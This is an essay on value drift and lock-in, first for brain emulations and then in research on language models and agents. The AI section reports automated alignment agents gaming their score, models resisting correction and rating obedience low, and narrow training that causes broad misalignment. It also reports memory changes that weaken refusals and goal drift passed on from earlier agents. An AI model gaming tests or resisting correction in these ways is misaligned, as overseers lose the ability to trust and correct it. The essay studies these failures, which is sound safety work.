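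Hanson's emulations escape this fate mainly because nobody yet knows how to redesign them. In his 1994 essay he wrote that once people understood the brain well enough to modify it substantially, the era he was describing would end and prediction would become much harder. Bostrom's fear concerns what could happen after that. Some valued traits would probably survive because they are useful. Humour, for example, might help a team that works long hours. But competition would preserve only as much humour as was useful. Similarly, seeking variety only when it is useful would preserve only part of what people value in it.

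### Shulman's loyal copies

Shulman also describes how a group of emulations could stop its members' values from changing:

1. The group tests an emulation's loyalty with exhaustive psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of its software.
2. It saves the emulation's state once it is satisfied.
3. It makes as many copies as it needs from that state, all with the same motives at the start.
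4. It deletes each copy after a short period of work, before experience can change the copy's values, and replaces it with a fresh one.

Shulman calls a group whose members accept such sacrifices a "superorganism". The method would also make the group more productive, because it could save a worker at her most alert and start every task from that moment. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Selection would therefore favour groups with stable values, even if they adopted the method only to save money.

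The copies would have to agree to their own deletion, and Shulman thinks some people's views would already allow it. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death, if other copies carried on their work.

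An emulation who cared only about her own future might want to make her copies less selfish. Suppose she is about to split into two and cares equally about both people she will become. If each inherits her selfishness unchanged, they will compete with each other. She would now prefer that each also cared about the other. Copying a mind exactly does not always fulfill its wishes, because a wish for "my own happiness" refers to someone different in each copy.

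Shulman sees both danger and promise in such groups. Billions of copies of one saved state could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or maintain what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Rival states might use joint teams of their copies to verify a treaty. He concludes that people might do best to choose, test and cultivate the first emulations carefully, while they still have some influence over which minds get copied.

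### Hanson's reply

Hanson's blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* questions whether shared values would be worth the effort. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that anyone can copy into every part of a large system. In real minds, values may not separate so cleanly from everything else. As parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

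Replacing workers with fresh copies of one saved mind would also slow innovation. If one copy learns surgery and another learns bridge design, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind with both skills. A mind chosen for its average ability across all tasks may be worse at each task than a specialist. Humans have already evolved to work in loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making them even more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

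Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that this life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its computer. Copies of the same highly trained worker would find it easier to cooperate, but Hanson sees no reason for such cooperation to spread to a whole civilisation.

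This is a strong objection to the claim that superorganisms would win an open competition, but a weaker one to the claim that they could keep their values stable. A group willing to give up some innovation could still replace its workers every evening, and the loss might matter little to a government without rivals.

In a later post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson discusses the values that copies would pick up from one another. He uses "cultural drift" to mean that a society's norms move away from whatever helps it survive. This differs from the usual definition of value drift because it doesn't depend on whether the society's members approve of the change. He thinks modern human cultures drift quickly because they face weak selection and have little variety, and cites falling fertility as one result.

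Digital minds modeled on ours would also get their norms from a culture. Hanson expects them to face much stronger selection, because their wages could fall to subsistence level, where poverty and war would again eliminate failing cultures. He is unsure how varied their cultures would be, since cheap communication would make them more alike but groups might manage the transition to digital life in different ways. He sees no reason for their natural rate of drift, relative to how fast everything else changes, to differ much from ours.

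Emulations' values could change quickly in calendar time even if they changed no faster per year of experience than ours do, because emulations could run very fast. Hanson expects a typical speed of about a thousand times human speed, which would let an emulation live through three centuries in less than four months. In that time, its culture could grow as distant from that of its biological relatives as the eighteenth century is from today. Hanson thinks people should accept changes in digital minds that are similar in kind and degree to those humans would have gone through anyway, even if they happen sooner. He also warns that strict human control might prolong the drift by preventing digital minds from forming their own cultures.

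### Storing values without errors

Emulations might want to avoid drift altogether, and some causes would be easier to remove than others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, identify four things that change people's values:

- changes in the body, such as starvation
- ageing
- social pressure
- new information and arguments

An emulation would never need to starve, and its designers could stop it from ageing, although Hanson expects any brain to grow inflexible after a few centuries of experience. Losing the body would remove some causes of value change, but also some influences that keep values stable. Social pressure and new arguments would affect an emulation as much as anyone else.

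Software can also accumulate errors in storage, but engineers know how to deal with those. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record of its founders' values and checks them once a year. Each copy has a 0.001 chance of having gone wrong since the last check. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same way, and the chance of at least two failures is

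3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. After each check, the institution replaces any copy that the others have outvoted, so single errors never build up. More copies make the record far safer:

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Expected wrong majorities in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
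| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.000035 |

Finnveden and colleagues point out that the error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies rises, and that modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less storage. The method works only if copies fail independently. A meteor hitting the building would destroy all seven copies, so the institution would have to keep them in different places.

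The same method can protect a running program if several computers carry out each step and pass on the most common result. But it corrects only computing errors, and a mind that changes its values after reading a persuasive book has not made one. If three identical copies read the same book in the same circumstances, all three will change in the same way, so the vote will not correct the change.

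Differences between the copies help only if the change happens by chance. Suppose each copy has a different background and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of abandoning the original values after reading the book. A vote among three copies is then as reliable as the vote about storage errors. But if the book has a 90 per cent chance of persuading each copy, the majority will abandon the original values 97 per cent of the time, so voting makes the change more likely than it would be with a single copy.

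Finnveden and colleagues think that learning could cause value drift if a mind's goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. Learning may also change the mind's concepts. For example, someone who has promised to protect "the family" may, after years of reading, no longer mean the same thing by the word. A mind that never learned anything would avoid these problems, but it would be useless in a changing world.

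### Resets, supervisors and the original judge

Resets limit how long a mind has to change. Suppose an emulation has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of a lasting change in its values. If it runs continuously, the chance that its values have changed within a year is about 31 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). If a saved copy replaces it every morning, the chance that its values have changed never rises above 0.1 per cent. This is why Shulman's short-lived workers would stay loyal.

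Some jobs take too long for daily resets, because a researcher who forgot everything overnight would never finish a project. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, approving each new design or conclusion. An institution could also restart its original minds to judge each difficult decision.

A restarted judge might need to learn so much about the new situation that she was no longer quite the original. To limit this, the institution could brief several copies separately, with the arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the original values would be deciding the case. The institution could also give the original an accurate summary of what a more experienced copy had come to want. If she was sure that the copy had broken a rule she never wanted broken, the copy's values had probably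 drifted.

The same procedures could also prevent change for the better. A young woman who has never been a parent might not understand a summary of what her older copy cares about, and might reject a change she would have welcomed after going through it. Finnveden and colleagues note that their methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as those most people would want to avoid. A sufficiently fearful institution could go further and forbid any philosophy that might lead its members to reconsider their values. Its values might then last for millions of years, even if reflection would have shown them to be incoherent.

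The testing raises ethical problems. To learn what an emulated person really wanted, examiners could hold thousands of conversations with separate copies, put some under severe stress, alter the simulated chemistry of others and leave some in strange surroundings for years. Finnveden and colleagues describe these methods to show how much someone with such access could find out. They acknowledge that using some of them on human minds would be seriously wrong, but a less scrupulous institution might do so anyway.

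They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to. They concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift, and they claim only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. They also think newly designed AI systems would suit the purpose better than emulations. Copies of a person might quarrel, since each would want its own happiness, and people's values change in ways that serve no purpose. Their argument therefore supports the possibility of stable values more strongly than that of stable *human* values, at least for unmodified emulations.

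### Fixing one's own values

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that people will probably be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely in future, an ability he calls strong self-modification. He thinks this is clearest for digital people, because their preferences would be stored in code.

MacAskill worries that some people would edit their own motivations to stop themselves from changing. A religious zealot might choose to be so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might make his support for his party irrevocable to prove his loyalty. More moderate people might be pressured to adopt an unshakeable hatred of whatever views their community condemned. In each case, social pressure, which an emulation would still feel, could lead someone to stop responding to any later argument.

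Goal preservation can fix a mind's values without an explicit lock. MacAskill describes "self-protective" preferences, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher together with a wish to keep that wish. Someone with both wishes could still edit them but would never want to.

The consequences would be greater if such people held power and never died. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Roger Dearnaley also uses Stalin as a warning in his forum post *3. Uploading*, where he argues that an accurate emulation would have all the drives of a human being but, like Stalin, would not necessarily care about other people. Preserving a person's values perfectly would also preserve any cruelty in them.

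Hanson had already criticised MacAskill's reasoning in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values greatly, and software never dies but changes all the time.

Hanson's examples show what happens to things that people keep using, such as software that programmers change to add features or to run on new machines. An old program left on a disk does not change, though it may no longer run. The institutions that MacAskill describes would store the original mind in the same way and reload it to check on its successors. Hanson's point still applies to the checking, because the reloaded mind has to understand the present well enough to judge it, and nobody has shown that a mind can learn that much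 and keep its values intact.

### Unwanted drift and unwanted permanence

The obvious victim of unwanted drift is the earlier self, who would have objected to the result and still can if someone saved a copy of her. The victim of unwanted permanence is harder to identify. A zealot who edits himself so that he can never change his mind approves of the edit both before and after, so his values have not drifted by the usual definition. The person with reason to complain is the one he would have become with an open mind, and the edit prevents that person from ever existing. A test that consults only earlier selves will therefore detect drift but miss lock-in.

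A saved copy also makes drift easier to reverse, as long as someone in power wants to reverse it. After lock-in, no one in power would want to. Lock-in can also happen gradually, through steps that would not look permanent at the time. MacAskill gives the example of leaders who can secure their power for ten years and use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty.

The two risks call for different precautions, and precautions against one can increase the other. MacAskill would like a long period of safe, open debate before humanity commits to any values. That would require institutions strong enough to stop competition from determining those values first. Hanson replies that powers strong enough to limit competition might fix values in place much sooner than competition would. Neither can cite a precedent, because no human institution has been able to copy its officials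 or restart its founders.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its members endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. With emulations, even voting would need new rules, because Cleo could make a million copies of herself before an election and win it without persuading anyone. Dearnaley proposes that all the copies of one original person should share a single vote. That would stop Cleo from outvoting Ana and Ben, but her million copies would have only one vote between them, even though each may since have come to want something different.

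## Evidence from AI systems whose values can be changed

Nobody can yet compare an emulation with the person it came from, but researchers can make a similar comparison using a language model. They can save a copy, change the original, and give both versions the same questions and tasks. The results depend partly on which part of the system they change.

### What current systems can edit

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the stored numbers that training adjusts, and on the text it receives. Some of that text is a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model processes before each conversation. An *agent* is a model that other software runs repeatedly to carry out a long task. Agents often store notes for later sessions in memory files, and many can rewrite both the notes and their own instructions.

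*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts what can change in such an agent into five layers. The deepest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The next is post-training, in which developers use far less data to turn the predictor into a helpful assistant. The other layers are the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any later changes to its weights. Tallam points out that the most influential layers are the hardest to inspect. People can read a new line in an agent's instructions, but they can't tell what a changed weight does by looking at it.

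Some experimental agents rewrite the program that runs them. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) lists several, including the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which change their own logic or prompts, guided by their scores on a task. Agents that change their own weights are rarer. *SEABench* (2026), a test of agents that revise their own memory and skills, cites earlier experiments in which agents updated their own weights. But in April 2026 Tallam still treated such changes as not yet common, and nothing public since suggests that developers let released models retrain themselves at will.

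AI models help to train other models. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the most advanced models were already contributing to the development of their successors. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains other models, with little human help, to reduce faults such as flattery and political bias.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested this on a larger scale. It covered ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as lying under pressure, seeking power, and agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and received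 a score.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's test score from 0.6 to 0.7 closed a quarter of the gap. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers 20 per cent. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

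The corrective training may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Their accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers' check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Training a model out of one fault may therefore be nearly as imprecise as using a drug to dull one craving.

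Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the result covers only the ten failures and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

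These results show how few resources one AI system needs to change another's behaviour. People chose the faults and the tests, so the results don't show what an AI system would choose to change. The agents sometimes tried to raise the score instead of correcting the fault. Of their 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, usually by rerunning the same training in the hope of a luckier result.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

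Training can also change much more than anyone intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. When the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of character would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

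*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, even when researchers leave the original weights unchanged and train only an add-on of a few thousand parameters.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before the narrow training and seemed to represent the model's character. When the researchers blocked activity along these directions during that training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added such activity to a model that had received no harmful training, the rate rose with the amount added, up to 45.4 per cent.

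This fits the persona selection model, which holds that later training selects a character the network could already play. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds support by showing that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The cause is still disputed, however. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, in which case the model has not simply switched from one intact character to another.

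Whatever the mechanism, the change is easier to make than to undo. In the persona study, editing the weights after the narrow training left the new disposition in place. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which further training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment reappeared when a prompt resembled the original training material. Similarly, an animal's response that has faded in one place can return in another. A developer who tested the retrained model only with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that its old character was back.

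### Does pretraining work like a biological anchor?

Some experiments suggest that models also resist change, because something pulls them back towards what they learned first. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this *elasticity*. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well needs little extra information to reproduce it. Suppose a model has learned a very large set of data D₁, such as its pretraining text, and a small set D₂, such as examples of good behaviour. Now someone trains it briefly on something else. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the resulting losses of fit to the two sets, and |D₁| and |D₂| are their sizes, the theory predicts

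|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂.

A theorem by Ji and colleagues implies that if the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the set of good examples, the model should lose its good behaviour a thousand times as fast as it loses what it learned in pretraining. They compare the two sets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull. The theorem relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they say needs more testing. It also treats the model as if it had learned from both sets at once, although developers train in stages.

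In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive snapshots of a model during post-training and measured whether it was easier to train a later snapshot to imitate an earlier one or the reverse. They compared all three pairs of snapshots for each combination of three models and three sets of training data. In all 27 comparisons, training the later snapshot to imitate the earlier one produced a smaller prediction error. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

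In the second experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but their safety declined fastest before levelling off. The early decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the further training has moved a model from its pretrained state, the more strongly it is pulled back towards that state.

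This pattern closely resembles weight regain, since the people who lost the most weight on semaglutide also regained it fastest after stopping. But the body regains weight on its own, while a trained model doesn't change until someone trains it again. Ji and colleagues' models lost their safe behaviour because the researchers trained them on unsafe answers, and a person might also change if someone worked hard enough to change her.

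Harmless training is a better test of whether pretraining anchors a model's behaviour, because it does not push the model towards bad behaviour. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on ordinary, non-malicious data also weakened models' safeguards. This is closer to a relapse, but the later training might only have disturbed a weakly fixed habit. To show that pretraining was pulling the model back, researchers would need to find that its behaviour moved specifically towards that of the original pretrained model after many different kinds of harmless training.

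Pretraining also differs from a biological drive in what it preserves. Hunger returns with roughly its old strength and object. Pretraining text was written by people with widely different values, so a model that returned to its pretrained state would become better at continuing any of their texts, without necessarily acquiring one person's drives. The work on emergent misalignment suggests that pretraining fixes which characters a model can easily play, while a small amount of later training decides which one it usually plays. If so, pretraining does much to keep a model's range of characters stable but little to keep its usual character stable.

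Tallam likens pretraining to a biological endowment because the agent cannot change it from within, but developers can change it by choosing the text. Ji and colleagues suggest removing harmful material before pretraining, but note that this is expensive. An AI system that could retrain itself would probably start with small changes that take little compute, and these improvements would be as fragile as the ones its developers make. If it used a few thousand examples to make itself more patient, it might lose some of that patience the next time it trained itself on chemistry.

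### Asking models what they would change

In late 2025, one researcher asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI what they would change about themselves. The questionnaire covered 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "slow". For each trait, the models rated two modifications, one that would give them more of it and one that would give them less, on a scale from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly wants). The researcher then compared these ratings with their own separate scores for how desirable each trait was in a safe AI.

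Every model opposed about 25 plainly harmful changes, such as becoming more dishonest or more power-seeking. Most favored becoming more helpful, honest and ethical, with average ratings between 3.9 and 5.0. They gave much lower ratings to becoming more "controllable", "obedient" or "submissive", with averages between 1.2 and 3.8.

The correlation between the safety scores and the answers differed sharply between companies. For Anthropic's models it was between about 0.62 and 0.73. A correlation of 0.72 means that the safety scores account for about half of the variation in the answers (0.72² ≈ 0.52). For xAI's Grok 4.1 the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researcher concluded that safe preferences reflect what a company trains for, and that capable models do not arrive at them naturally. The xAI result supports this, although capable models might still have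 a natural tendency toward safe preferences that is weak enough for training to overcome.

The answers may also reflect how pleasant the words sound. A model might reject "deceptive" because the word sounds unpleasant, without having any view about deception. When the researcher adjusted for how positively people rate each word, the correlations became negative for the Grok models and shrank by between 31 and 77 per cent for the models from the other four companies. The scoring was one person's judgement, and it counted a wish for autonomy as unsafe.

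The models' answers had no consequences for them, so they had no reason to choose carefully. GPT-4o's answers strongly opposed making it more manipulative, yet OpenAI had acknowledged that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". People's accounts of themselves can also fail to match their behaviour, as the ReSource Project found with its meditators.

*Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology* went further by making the changes that two models had asked for. Its author used another AI model to expand a standard personality questionnaire from 200 statements to 5,000. Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B rated the statements as themselves, as they would want their ideal future selves to answer, and as an ideal AI assistant would answer. For the ideal-future-self ratings, the models were told that their answers would be used to train them.

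Qwen's ideal self was very different from its description of its present self. Its answers favoured a more anxious future self, among other changes, so the ideal was not just a picture of the perfect assistant. Gemma's ideal was much closer to its present self. The author then trained each model to give its ideal answers when asked to answer as itself, and tested it on statements left out of the training. Qwen moved part of the way towards its ideal, while Gemma's changes were inconsistent.

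After the training, the author asked the models about their ideal selves again. This was a small test of the problem in the Gandhi thought experiment, where his standards changed with every pill. If a model's ideal moved each time the model approached it, repeated edits could carry it a long way. The ideals changed little, perhaps becoming slightly more moderate. The author warns that the ideals may have been stable, or that the training may only have failed to carry over to a differently worded question. The second possibility is serious because Qwen's new answers disappeared entirely when it reasoned step by step before answering.

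The results are preliminary, and the author had not yet thoroughly checked the expanded questionnaire. The results also don't show that either model had second-order desires, since a model can describe an ideal self by prediction alone. In some other experiments, models acted during training in ways that protected their existing values from change, which is stronger evidence of goal preservation than a questionnaire can provide.

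### Agents that write their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or announced that it had finished. In a third of the runs, the model was told it could do whatever it liked with the tools. In the others, it was told to make itself either happier or better, in whatever sense it chose. Each model completed nine runs, usually with a limit of 20 versions.

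| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |

Whether a run ended depended more on the model than on the task. The two Claude models usually stopped after one to three versions, on the grounds that their tests had found nothing to fix. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still had not stopped. About 30 per cent of the distinct words in each version were new, and the model described its revisions as significant advances.

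Stroganov tested whether the new prompts were better by having each model answer the same question under an old prompt and a new one, then pick the better answer without knowing which was which. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's new prompts did worse than the old ones in eight of 18 comparisons and better in only three. The formal proofs of goal preservation assume that an agent knows what its modifications will do, but these agents did not know this. Tětek and colleagues showed that errors in choosing a successor can compound, but GPT-4o's many revisions seem to have made little difference.

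The prompts' stated values changed much less than their wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts, even in the run of 101 versions. In runs without an assigned goal, an average of 67 per cent of a run's prompts mentioned curiosity or exploration, 63 per cent mentioned honesty or truth, and 91 per cent mentioned helpfulness. None used the language of domination or power-seeking. The percentages may be too high, because the count included any word that contained a search term.

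The references to curiosity are slight evidence against the argument that a reflecting AI would discard it, because the models added the word to an empty page without being asked. But a model can praise curiosity in a prompt without giving up anything to keep it. Stroganov also measured only what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved under them.

The persistence may also have a simple explanation. The models could change their instructions but not their weights, so the same network wrote every version. If its training made it likely to write about honesty, it would do so each time. The fixed weights would then account for the stability, and the experiment shows what happens when a mind can edit its description of itself but not its weights.

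Even the models' self-descriptions changed when the task encouraged this. In the runs about happiness, GPT-4o's early prompts described it as an AI without human emotions. By the tenth version, the prompts no longer referred to it as an AI, and the last ones described finding "deep joy" in existence. In one run, Grok-4 dropped its brand name at the first revision and called itself Lumen.

Liang and colleagues gave agents initial values and measured the effect on their work. They used the four broad groups in Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and concern for others. Each agent spent 15 sessions improving a computer program and read a short statement of one group of values before each session. The researchers ran ten agents for each group of values on each of six tasks. Across the tasks, a randomly chosen agent with openness values would beat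 one with conservation values about 79 per cent of the time, if there were no ties. Agents with openness values also did better than agents with no stated values.

In a further experiment, the researchers let the agents revise their values as they worked. Differences in performance between the groups narrowed as the best groups got worse and the worst got better. The agents may have been returning to the underlying model's original habits, which would fit the idea that its weights act as an anchor. But agents can get similar scores for different reasons, and some may have abandoned their assigned values because they hindered the task.

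### Changes that survive in memory

Restoring an agent's old instructions does not always restore its old behaviour. Tallam tested this with an agent instructed to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. He replaced those instructions with new ones to be concise and decisive and to use few caveats. A simulated user then repeatedly praised speed and confidence, and the agent chose which of these exchanges to save in its memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original instructions but left the memory in place.

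He tested the agent on five risky workplace decisions, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 7 on how strongly they showed the new, decisive style and how well they matched the agent's instructions at the time.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New instructions, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
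| New instructions and memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original instructions restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The new instructions had raised the decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam restored the original instructions. Someone who read only the agent's instructions would have thought it was careful again.

The experiment is small, as Tallam acknowledges, and it lacked a control agent that kept its original instructions while building up the same kind of memory. One of the user's messages asked the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness, so the agent may have kept answering quickly because it was following that stored request, as it would have done even if nobody had edited its instructions. The memory was also easy to delete, and deleting it would presumably have restored the agent's original behaviour, because its weights had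 never changed.

Memory can change an agent's behavior in more worrying ways, even when no one edits its instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that save lessons from past tasks for use in later ones. After accumulating such lessons, one coding agent running a large Qwen model refused harmful requests 45 per cent less often, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In another setting, the decline came suddenly, after particular incidents. *SEABench* argues that comparing an agent before and after it changes does not show which failures its own changes caused and which happened by chance.

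*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from an assigned goal when other goals compete with it, or after pursuing another goal as a means to an end. All the agents in the study drifted more when they had to adapt over a long task and faced pressure to abandon the goal, partly because they increasingly continued the patterns in their earlier actions as the task went on.

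More recent agents resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This matters for any plan to keep a mind's values stable by restarting it from a saved copy, as Shulman suggests for emulations. If each copy reads the previous copy's notes, it can pick up the drift that the restart was meant to remove.
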